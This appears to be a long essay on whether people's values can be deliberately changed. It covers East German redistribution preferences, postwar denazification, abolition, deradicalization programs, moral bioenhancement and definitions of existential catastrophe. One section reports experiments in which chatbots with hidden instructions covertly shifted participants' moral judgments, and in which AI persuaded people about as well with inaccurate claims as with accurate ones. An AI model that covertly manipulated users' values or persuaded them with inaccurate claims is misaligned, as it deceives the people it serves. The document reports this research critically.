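East Germans lived until 1990 under Communism, which changed far more than the school curriculum. Germany wasn't divided according to who favored socialism, so the division works as a rough experiment. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favored state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under Communism longest. In a 2005 working-paper version, they calculated that preferences in East and West would take one to two generations to converge completely.

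That now looks somewhat optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing much more slowly than before. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents passed these preferences on to their children.

The East German case is good evidence that a political system can change what people want from government for decades, but it is less clear that deliberate teaching caused the change. NBER's summary of the research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause. But people who had spent their working lives with extensive redistribution might have come to expect it without being taught to, which would fit Manfredo and his co-authors' view that values follow conditions and habits.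 Support for redistribution is also an attitude to a policy, which someone could hold out of self-interest, though the gap between East and West Germans remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for economic incentives.

Values can also survive several changes of regime. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively antisemitic program competed in German elections. Voigtländer and Voth divided towns into thirds by how well these parties did between 1890 and 1912. In 1996 and 2006, nearly 8% of residents in the top third were committed antisemites, compared with a little over 2% in the bottom third. Between 1912 and 1996, Germany had been an empire, a republic, a dictatorship, two rival states and a reunited democracy.

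Voigtländer and Voth's working paper gives some idea of how this happens. The link between past votes and present hostility was stronger among people who said their family or friends agreed with one another about foreigners, and weaker in cities that had taken in large numbers of Germans expelled from the East after the war. The children of immigrants tended to be about as hostile to foreigners as their German neighbors were, although their parents weren't. These findings are close to what Manfredo and his co-authors would predict, since a community appears to keep its members' values stable until much of its membership changes.

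Local history also affected how well Nazi schooling worked. In places where antisemitic parties had won no votes before 1914, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where these parties had won 10% of the vote, the estimated gap was about 8 points. In strongholds of left-wing parties, people who grew up under the Nazis were not significantly more antisemitic on the broader measure. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no detectable difference.

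Even a totalitarian state succeeded most where people already half agreed with it. If the same is true of tolerance, a campaign against fanaticism will work best in the places that need it least. None of these studies tested that, but the pattern is a reason for caution about treating the German result as proof that a government can teach anything it likes.

### Trying to undo hatred

The Allies tried to reverse what the Nazis had taught, in different ways in each occupation zone. The American program was the most intrusive. It affected a quarter of the people in the zone and required many Germans to visit concentration camps or watch films about them. It often dealt with minor offenders quickly and harshly and left the most serious cases until last. By then enthusiasm had faded, and many important Nazis escaped punishment. By 1948, more than 80% of the civil servants the Americans had dismissed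 were back at work. Support for denazification among Germans in the zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949.

The British concentrated on removing powerful Nazis and kept other dismissals to a minimum. The Soviet authorities were thorough in removing tainted judges and senior officials, but encouraged ordinary Nazi party members with no record of serious crimes to join the Communists. Voigtländer and Voth compared antisemitism in the four former occupation zones half a century later, both with and without adjusting for how each town had voted between 1890 and 1933.

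| Former occupation zone | Committed antisemites, 1996 and 2006 | Difference from the level that earlier votes predict |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | +2.9 points |
| American | 6.7% | +1.9 points |
| British | 3.9% | −0.6 points |
| Soviet | 3.0% | −1.7 points |

They think that Germans resented the American program because it seemed unfair, and that the narrower British program met less resistance. On this reading, re-education can move a society in the intended direction if it concentrates on prominent offenders, but a heavy-handed version achieves little or backfires. The British and American zones differed in the same way within 100 kilometers of their shared border, so general differences between northern and southern Germany are less likely to explain the gap.

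Still, the survey didn't test the fairness interpretation. The Soviet zone then spent forty years as a Communist state with its own schools and press, and the sample includes few towns from the French zone. The comparison also can't show whether re-education worked overall, because every part of Germany underwent it.

Older surveys suggest that the postwar occupation did little to reduce antisemitism among German adults. American officials estimated in 1946 that almost 40% of Germans were antisemites. German surveys in the early 1950s put the figure at about a third, and later ones found similar proportions into the 1970s. In 1989, a West German survey classified 14% of respondents as having extreme or significantly negative views of Jews. The surveys used different definitions, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, it came too late for the occupation to have been the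 main direct cause. The timing fits better with older Germans gradually being replaced by people who had grown up after the war. Postwar schools may have helped make those younger people less antisemitic, but so may prosperity and a stable democracy.

### The abolition of slavery

Researchers can compare provinces that receive a new textbook in different years, but campaigns rarely allow such a comparison. The British campaign against slavery, for example, clearly succeeded, but the reasons for its success are still disputed. In the 1780s British ships were carrying tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic each year. Campaigners organized petitions and boycotts of slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

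Historians disagree about whether the campaign against the British slave trade changed the law by changing people's values. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies were in economic decline and that Britain's growing industries had less and less reason to protect them, so the moral argument won once accepting it would do little economic harm. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave trade and the plantations were still valuable when Parliament acted, and that Britain gave up the trade against its economic interest.

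Even if Drescher is right, the campaign may not have changed anyone's values. It may have organized people who already disapproved of slavery but had never had a way to show it. Industrial change could also have affected opinion indirectly, since people who lived by wages in growing towns may have found slavery harder to accept than their grandparents did. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by rebelling, most successfully in the French colony that became Haiti. These influences are hard to separate because there were no opinion surveys, and we can't observe how Britain would have industrialized without an abolitionist movement.

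Most slaveholders were never persuaded that slavery was wrong. Parliament paid British owners £20 million in compensation, and in the American South, where cotton was still very profitable, slavery ended only after a civil war. Yet open defenders of slavery are now rare in both countries. This suggests a sequence that both sides in the conservation dispute could accept. A determined movement changed the law before the people who profited from slavery had changed their minds, and later generations who grew up without slavery came to see it as obviously wrong. If so, a movement may only need enough support to change the rules, and then enough time for most people's values to follow.

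### Values as a tool of environmental policy

Governments have begun to treat values as a target for policy. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for its member governments, completed an assessment of "transformative change" in December 2024. The assessment defines transformative change as a fundamental, system-wide shift in views, structures and practices. One of its five recommended strategies is to shift society's views and values so that people recognize how closely humans and nature are connected.

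IPBES agrees with Ives and Fischer on this point. Its other strategies are to conserve places that matter to people and nature, reform the industries that do the most damage, transform economic systems, and make government more inclusive and accountable. Manfredo and his co-authors could support much of this, because it changes the rules and conditions people live under.

Combining the strategies makes sense if schools, workplaces and laws all help to keep values in place, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If a government adopted all five at once and its citizens came to care more about nature, it wouldn't know whether the lessons, the new laws or rising incomes had caused the change. Introducing the lessons in some regions a few years before others, as China did with its textbooks, would make their effect much easier to identify, especially if researchers measured general values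 and behavior as well as attitudes. The Chinese results are also a reason not to rely on lessons alone, since the government controlled the textbooks and still failed to make its students greener.

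## Whether individual people's values can be changed

School programs like those in China and India slightly shift the values of whole classes. A violent movement has far fewer members than a school system has pupils, so it might be more practical to change its members' values one person at a time, by talking to them, rehabilitating those in custody or, as some philosophers suggest, treating them medically. In that case, Premise 3 requires that someone can change a particular adult's values in a chosen direction, and that the change lasts.

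### Arguing with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad conduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the conduct again, and 47 of them rated it a third time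 about two weeks later.

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. These are the averages for the 26 returning participants whom it had pushed both ways:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chat | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues found immediate effects of 1.6 standard deviations for strictness and 0.7 for leniency. At the follow-up two weeks later, the effects were more than 2 and about 1. By comparison, the classroom program in India moved attitudes by 0.18 standard deviations. The increase between Teng and colleagues' two measurements was small enough to be chance, so their results are better evidence that the effects lasted than that they grew. Ratings of how much punishment the person deserved did not change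 consistently. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they hadn't noticed it was trying to persuade them.

The design may exaggerate the effect, because the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first rating. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one the next time even if nobody argues with them, which is called regression to the mean. The neutral conversations don't reveal it because they followed both high and low first ratings, so the movements cancel out in the average. Regression to the mean could also explain why the shift didn't fade. A few minutes later people remember their first answer and may repeat it, but after two weeks they have probably forgotten it. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Choosing at random which way the chatbot argued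 would have been a more convincing check.

### A verdict on one case and a ranking of values

Rahman and his co-authors also used short conversations with chatbots, but the shift they found had almost disappeared by the next task. The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Teng and colleagues asked participants about the same manager and the same relative they had discussed, so someone who heard a good excuse for the manager could remember it two weeks later and apply it again. Rahman and colleagues used a form of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers general values. Their participants answered different items each time, and the last set followed a new dilemma that they had not discussed with any chatbot, so a memorable argument about the first dilemma would be of little use.

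The chatbots also had different instructions. Rahman and colleagues told theirs not to recommend anything or promote any value, so the shift toward self-interest was a side effect. People came to rate achievement and power higher, while their unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly fell. A chatbot instructed to change someone's values might have a longer-lasting effect, but neither experiment tested that.

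The results are compatible, because a short conversation can change a verdict on one case for at least two weeks without changing the standard behind it. The title of Teng and colleagues' paper therefore overstates what they measured. They had also picked cases on which people felt only moderately sure, with average confidence in a pilot study ranging from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. One case was whether a teammate should pass the ball only to his friends, a question central to few people's lives.

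There is some evidence that changes in general values can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments aimed at changing people's value priorities, mostly with small to medium effects. In one experiment they discuss, a 30-minute exercise encouraged people to convince themselves that caring about others matters, and the effect was still detectable four weeks later. The participants did much of the persuading themselves, and someone certain of the opposite view would probably refuse to do that.

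### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Four larger experiments show how much persuasion wears off. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something nonpolitical.

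Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Two sessions of coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This looks more like changing what people believe about a policy than changing what they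 want from it.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A two-week follow-up, like the one in Hong Kong, could easily miss such a decline. Repeated conversations might keep an effect going, but these experiments tested only single conversations.

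Persuasion may also work best between people who already share some values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. Commenters succeeded more often when the values they expressed elsewhere were already close to the other person's, and when the two sides' expressed values drew closer during the exchange. These are only correlations, and the users had asked for counterarguments. But they fit the old rhetorical advice to start from what the listener already cares about, which may be hard to do with a fanatic.

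### Conversations on the doorstep

The best-known evidence that a human conversation can have a lasting effect comes from a trial in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran it after helping to expose irregularities in an earlier study of doorstep persuasion, which the journal *Science* retracted. Canvassers spoke for about ten minutes with voters who answered the door, about either transgender people or recycling, with the topic assigned at random. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people go through something similar.

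Voters who had this conversation felt more warmly toward transgender people, and the effect lasted for at least three months. The difference was about as large as the improvement in Americans' feelings toward gay people between 1998 and 2012. The surveys that measured it seemed unrelated to the visit, so voters had less reason than laboratory participants to say what the canvassers wanted to hear.

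This result is encouraging for efforts to widen the moral circle, because it suggests that ordinary people can come to take an unfamiliar group's interests more seriously after one friendly conversation. But the survey measured attitudes toward only one group, and nobody tested whether the voters became more tolerant in general. The voters had also been willing to open the door and keep talking, which violent religious fanatics are less likely to do.

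### Giving up violence and giving up the ideology

Speckhard (2020) distinguishes two aims of rehabilitation programs for people who have fought for a violent movement. Deradicalization means changing a person's mindset and ideological beliefs, while disengagement means changing behavior, so that the person leaves the group and stops using violence. Each can happen without the other. A bomb maker who is tired of hiding and wants to see his children may quit while still believing that the bombings were right. Another may lose faith in the cause but stay because his comrades would kill him for leaving.

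Disengagement may be enough to protect the public in the next few years, but it does less to make the long-term future safer, because a man who still wants a holy war could return to fighting, vote for war or teach his sons to want it. Only deradicalization fully counts as deliberate value change, and even then some of what changes will be factual beliefs about the enemy.

In practice most programs mix the two. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says current programs combine counseling, help with trauma and job training, and use structured risk assessments to fit the mix to each person. EXIT-Deutschland, for example, helps neo-Nazis leave their movement. Some programs also have clerics or former extremists dispute the ideology directly.

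One influential approach to deradicalization treats ideology as secondary. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues argue that a major motive for joining violent movements is the wish to matter. A humiliated young man can become a hero by joining, and he learns from the movement's ideology that killing is heroic. If that is right, the way to get him out is to offer him another way to matter, such as a trade or a respected place in his community. A man who fights mainly for status never valued violence for its own sake, so he would keep his wish to matter and change only how he satisfies it. The theory fits a sincere believer less well, because he would see the offer of a good job as a bribe.

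The evidence so far favors practical help for extremists over attempts to change their ideology. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* screened 11,836 studies and found only 17 with a sufficiently robust evaluation. In these, attempts to change people's ideology were harder to carry out and on average less effective than attempts to help them leave their group and rejoin society. Education and vocational training did better than religious instruction or online efforts to challenge extremist ideas. The 17 studies have substantial weaknesses, according to the review, but a later screening of research from 2020 to 2024 produced largely similar findings.

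### The former Tamil Tigers

The most ambitious evaluation of a deradicalization program took place in Sri Lanka. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought from 1983 to 2009 for a separate Tamil state. After defeating them, the government detained about 12,000 people in rehabilitation centers. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, detainees could take classes ranging from mathematics to motor mechanics, received counseling, and had successful Tamil businesspeople, athletes and film stars as mentors.

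Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, compared 490 detainees who went through a full deradicalization program with 111 who received a minimal version. Both groups answered questions at the start and end of a year, including five about support for violent extremism and eleven about feelings of shame and insignificance. Extremism fell among detainees in the full program, and by more than among those in the minimal one. In a separate comparison, 179 released former insurgents expressed less extreme views than 144 similar Tamils who had not taken part in the insurgency.

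This evidence is better than most programs have, because it includes a comparison group and measurements before and after. But the 490 and the 111 were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start in ways that affected how they changed. Every group in detention received something, so nobody can tell how much extremism would have fallen anyway in the year after a lost war. XCEPT (2022), a research program on conflict, accepts that there is good evidence of success but notes that the Tigers had suffered a total military defeat. People whose movement still exists have more reason to keep believing. The comparison with other Tamils is also weakened because nobody measured the released members and their neighbors before the program.

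The detainees may not have answered the surveys sincerely. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a fierce attack on the research from a Tamil association, says that staff of the rehabilitation centers were present while detainees filled in the surveys, and that the authorities kept many people under surveillance after release. It also cites United Nations findings of torture and sexual violence at some of the centers. Detainees in that position had an obvious reason to play down any sympathy for the Tigers. Those in the full program may simply have learned better than the others which answers the staff wanted. The same article reports ties between two of the researchers and the program they were evaluating, although their paper described the team as unaffiliated with the government.

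It is also unclear how many of the detainees were extremists to begin with. Ilankai Tamil Sangam says the Tigers had conscripted many of them by force, and others had been involved for only a few days or hours at the end of the war. Sapan News' *What has a little-known post-war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) describes a medical volunteer at a government hospital who was put through the program as an alleged helper. By the government's own count, only 1,351 of the detainees, about 11%, had been leaders or taken an extensive part in operations. If the 490 people in the full program were typical, around 55 of them belonged to that group, and a fall in the average could come entirely from the other 435.

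Former fighters who kept up their ties with other former fighters remained significantly more extreme than those who did not, which fits the theory about significance. The program may therefore have worked best for people whose social circles had already changed.

### Why success is hard to measure

Many governments judge their deradicalization programs by how few graduates return to terrorism. If 5% of prisoners would have returned to terrorism without any help, a program that does nothing can report a 95% success rate. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 people in each of two groups, and few countries hold that many convicted terrorists.

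Selection makes the problem worse. CREST's *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming* says that participants include people who had already left their group voluntarily. Someone who signs up for help with leaving has probably begun to change, and the program may get credit for that change. CREST's *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* found that most participants in most programs show or report some benefit, but that there isn't enough data to say which programs work best.

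Random assignment would solve much of this, and it is possible even with dangerous men. In Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, researchers recruited 999 young men involved in crime and street life, 38% of whom had belonged to armed groups. The men drew colored chips to decide who would be offered eight weeks of group therapy, which taught self-control and helped them adopt a new identity as ordinary members of society. A separate lottery gave some men $200. Therapy followed by cash greatly reduced crime and violence for at least a year, and crime was still lower after ten years. This is stronger evidence than anything from Sri Lanka that violent adults can change permanently. However, most of the men were stealing to get by and had no ideology.

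### The case for changing moral psychology directly

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that talking and teaching will be enough. In a 2008 article and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that humanity should look for biomedical ways to make people more moral.

Their argument starts from human evolution. For most of our history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only those nearby, in the near future. Our moral feelings evolved to suit these conditions. We care about family and friends, distrust strangers, and discount what will happen in fifty years. A thousand deaths don't feel a thousand times as bad as one. We feel responsible for harm we cause with our own hands, but much less for harm we cause together with millions of others or fail to prevent.

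Modern technology has given people with these feelings the power to destroy cities and change the climate. Persson and Savulescu add that it is usually easier to do harm than good. A driver can kill several pedestrians in a moment, but rarely gets the chance to save as many. So as power grows, the harm a person can do grows faster than the good. Science and education make more people able to use that power, while moral teaching has improved behavior much more slowly over the centuries.

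They conclude that we should also try to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice by biological means. They think these dispositions have a biological basis, citing evidence such as a study in which identical twins responded to unfair offers more similarly than fraternal twins did. In 2008, they thought that if safe treatments existed, there would be strong reason to make them compulsory.

A reader can accept Persson and Savulescu's account of how evolution shaped human feelings and still reject their remedy. People with those same feelings agreed to protect the ozone layer, because the treaty required very little sympathy for distant strangers. Persson and Savulescu can reply that somebody must first want a treaty, and that voters in democracies find it hard to support sacrifices for foreigners and future generations, which is a reasonable worry about climate change.

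It is less clear how the remedy would help with fanatics, many of whom are already capable of great sacrifice for their own side. A drug that made them more altruistic might only make them more devoted to that side. Persson and Savulescu recognize that a few malevolent people could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a treatment would have to reach nearly everyone, including those least willing to take it.

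### What drugs and brain stimulation have done

Researchers have tested several drugs for effects on moral judgment and behavior, usually by giving healthy volunteers a single dose. The antidepressant citalopram, which increases the action of serotonin in the brain, is among the best studied. In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010), people who took it were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. They were also less likely to punish someone who proposed an unfair division of money by rejecting the offer. Whether these effects count as moral improvement depends on a person's moral views. Someone who wants to save the most lives will dislike the first effect, and someone who wants a stronger sense of justice, as Persson and Savulescu do, may dislike the second.

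A later experiment by Crockett's group (2015) used real pain. Volunteers could give up money to reduce the number of mild electric shocks that they or an anonymous stranger would receive. On a placebo, they gave up about 44 pence to spare a stranger one shock. On citalopram, they gave up about 73 pence, but they also paid more to spare themselves, so the drug seems to have made them more averse to harm in general. On levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, they paid about 35 pence to spare a stranger one shock, the same as they paid to spare themselves.

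Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who inhaled it trusted strangers with more money in a game with 58 players. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no such effect overall. Small experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues had meanwhile suggested that oxytocin increases favoritism toward one's own group, which would work against reducing fanaticism. Given the failed replication, that finding also needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

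Some researchers have stimulated the brain with a weak electric current through the scalp. Olivia Choy and colleagues (2018) gave 39 adults this stimulation for 20 minutes and 42 others a sham treatment. The next day, the stimulated group said they would be less likely to commit an assault described in a story than the sham group did. But the groups did not differ on a task meant to measure aggressive behavior, in which they could stick pins into an image of a doll. Christian Ruff and colleagues (2013) found that stimulating one area at the front of the brain made people share money more fairly when a partner could punish them, but less fairly when nobody could. The current seems to have changed how people responded to the threat of punishment rather than how much they cared about being fair.

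The clearest sign that medication can reduce harmful conduct outside the laboratory comes from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients. The men's crime rate was 32% lower while they were taking ADHD medication than while they were not, and the women's was 41% lower. This wasn't a randomized trial, but comparing people with themselves removes many differences between patients. The drugs plausibly helped them control impulses they already disapproved of. A terrorist who has spent two years on a plan doesn't lack self-control, and better concentration might make him more dangerous.

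### The committed few

None of these methods has been shown to change the terminal values of committed fanatics or of people who want to destroy civilization. The participants have mostly been students, online volunteers, voters willing to talk, and detainees, perhaps one in nine of whom had been heavily involved in violence.

Two studies come somewhat closer. In one, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, even among people who had said the theory was important to how they saw the world. This matters for fanaticism because much of the hatred in fanatical movements rests on false claims about the enemy. However, most participants still believed the theory to some degree,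 and conspiracy theories such as those about President Kennedy's assassination seldom require believers to commit violence.

Nafees Hamid and colleagues (2019) studied 30 men in Barcelona who supported a violent Islamist group. They asked the men how willing they would be to fight and die for various causes, including some the men held sacred, and then showed them lower ratings that supposedly came from their peers. Some of the men then lowered their own ratings. This suggests that even supporters of a violent group may be open to influence from people they see as on their side. However, the study measured only stated willingness, on one occasion, and the men were supporters rather than fighters.

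Individual fanatics sometimes change completely, but it is hard to find them before they do harm. Rehabilitation reaches people who have come forward or been caught by the police, and someone planning mass murder with a few trusted friends has good reason to avoid both. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, turned against the cult's leader only after releasing sarin on the Tokyo subway. When he confessed, he was in custody on a different, minor charge, and the police had not yet identified him as one of the attackers.

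## Judging outcomes when people disagree about what is good

Calling the values of the cult Aum Shinrikyo dangerous means taking a side on which outcomes are better. The cult preferred a world it had emptied of people to a world of living people. Almost everyone prefers the reverse, so taking a side is easy in this case. Anyone who had tried to change the mind of Ikuo Hayashi, a member of the cult, before the subway attack would have had no doubt about which way to change it.

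Other cases are harder to judge. Calling a value system dangerous requires a view about which outcomes are bad, and Premise 4 is the claim that people can judge this well enough to choose a direction for changing values. The obstacle is value pluralism, which means that people hold different views of what makes an outcome good and have no agreed way to settle between them.

### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

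The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) like its clarity but think it leaves too much out. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, makes rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. The eruption is the catastrophe under the simple definition, although the regime had done most of the damage long before.

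Three wider definitions cover the regime as well, but each contains at least one word that only a view about value can fill in.

| Source | What counts as an existential catastrophe | Words that need a view about value |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2013) | Intelligent life from Earth dies out prematurely, or permanently loses most of its potential for "desirable future development" | "Prematurely", "desirable" |
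| Ord (2020) | The destruction of humanity's long-term potential | "Potential" |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) | An event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value | "Value", "large" |

Bostrom is the most explicit about what he counts as a catastrophe. His list of existential catastrophes includes never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. *Democratising Risk* points out that, by this definition, if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

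Ord deliberately doesn't specify what humanity's potential consists of. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several readings. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, since the best future remains possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as it could, dictatorships again don't count as destroying potential, because they are catastrophes precisely when people don't behave well. She concludes that the reading that works is expected value, the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. This makes Ord's definition equivalent to the one he wrote with Cotton-Barratt.

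Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under a dictatorship is worth nothing. If a dictatorship takes over and humanity has a 1% chance of escape, the expected value of the future falls from 100 to 1. If the regime later removes that chance, humanity loses all the remaining expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this counts as two existential catastrophes.

"Value" here means whatever we care about and want in the world. This definition is neutral only while "we" is left unspecified. "Large" has no fixed threshold either, and Greaves says that 90% would be reasonable but so would 50%.

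Even Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent depends on a disputed view of what is good. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all tortured throughout their lives, after which the world returns to normal. She sees some reason to exclude this case, because it is unrealistic and because a narrower definition focuses attention on more likely dangers. But someone who cares mainly about suffering could reasonably ask why it should matter that the world recovered.

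### Hidden values, and a reply

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism (the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. They think few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of those. They admit that nobody has surveyed the wider public on transhumanism. They also acknowledge that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think it reckless to rely on one such view for a subject that concerns everybody.

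Cremer and Kemp think that leaving "value" and "potential" undefined doesn't solve the problem. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before holding the long reflection on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether the risk is low until we know what would count as losing our potential. Keeping every option open doesn't help, because nobody wants to keep the option of a permanent dystopia. In one respect, they prefer Bostrom's explicit commitments to the abstract definitions, because readers can see and reject those commitments.

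Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions that the usual definitions combine. Scientists would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more likely. Philosophers would study whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good. For the last question, Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject, which should be easier than agreeing on an ideal.

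The best reply to Cremer and Kemp starts from a footnote in which Greaves discusses definitions free of value words, though she isn't answering them there. If researchers defined existential catastrophe as the death of 99% of humanity or the rule of one government for a thousand years, everyone could agree on whether one had happened but would disagree about how bad it was. Under a definition based on value, everyone would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. The disagreement remains under both kinds of definition, and Greaves doesn't think either is clearly better for discussing it.

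The charge of circularity also has an answer, which is that people can identify some threats to the future without a complete account of what would make the future good. A family that can't agree on where to live can still agree to put out a kitchen fire. Cremer and Kemp concede part of this, since they accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options.

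But that answer covers only dangers that people can reduce without giving up something else. Forethought describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would make civilization permanently 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when civilization survives without this government, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Someone who cares less about diversity might put the loss at 0.5%, which would raise the value of accepting to 99.5 and make the world government the safer choice, even though both people agree about the weapons, the terrorists and the government's powers. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that reducing risk often requires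 choosing between values, even if some dangers are obvious before anyone has chosen.

### An invented example with four futures

The following example is invented, including its numbers. It is about a world that could end up in one of four futures.

- Future A is a plural world like ours, with many ways of life and a fair amount of misery.
- Future B contains vast happiness and some severe suffering.
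- Future C is painless extinction.
- Future D is permanent rule by one intolerant creed.

Each future gets a score under each of three moral views, and a higher score means a better future. The first score is the sum of everyone's welfare. The second counts only suffering, which lowers the score, so no future can score above zero. The third depends on how well existing communities continue, with their languages, faiths and customs.

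| View | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 3 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Least suffering | −3 | −9 | 0 | −8 |
| Continuity of communities | 4 | −2 | −10 | −5 |

B is best on the total welfare view, extinction on the least suffering view, and A on the continuity view. A society that contains all three views needs some rule for combining them. Suppose the society is heading for A, and separate movements are trying to bring about B, C and D. Here, a movement counts as a threat if its success would replace A with something worse.

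| Rule | Ranking, best first | Movements that count as threats |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A is better than D, and every other pair is undecided | D |
| Equal-weight average | A (1.3), B (−0.3), C (−3.3), D (−5.7) | B, C and D |
| Average with 60% on total welfare and 20% on each other view | B (3.8), A (2.0), C (−2.0), D (−5.0) | C and D |
| Worst score from any view | A (−3), D (−8), B (−9), C (−10) | B, C and D |

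The facts and scores are the same in every row, so which value systems count as dangerous depends only on the rule. People who want to fill the universe with happiness count as harmless under unanimity and as a mild threat under equal weights. If total welfare gets 60% of the weight, they are the people to support, and those who want to keep the world as it is are an obstacle to them. Under the worst-score rule, they count as more dangerous than the intolerant creed.

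### What everyone can accept

The unanimity rule ranks one future above another only if every view does. It resembles what the philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), called an overlapping consensus, in which citizens who disagree about religion and the meaning of life support the same political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic may defend freedom of worship because he believes God wants faith to be free, and an atheist may defend it because she doubts that anyone knows God's wishes. Rawls was writing about constitutions rather than the distant future, but the unanimity rule has a similar appeal because nobody has to give up their own view to accept the result.

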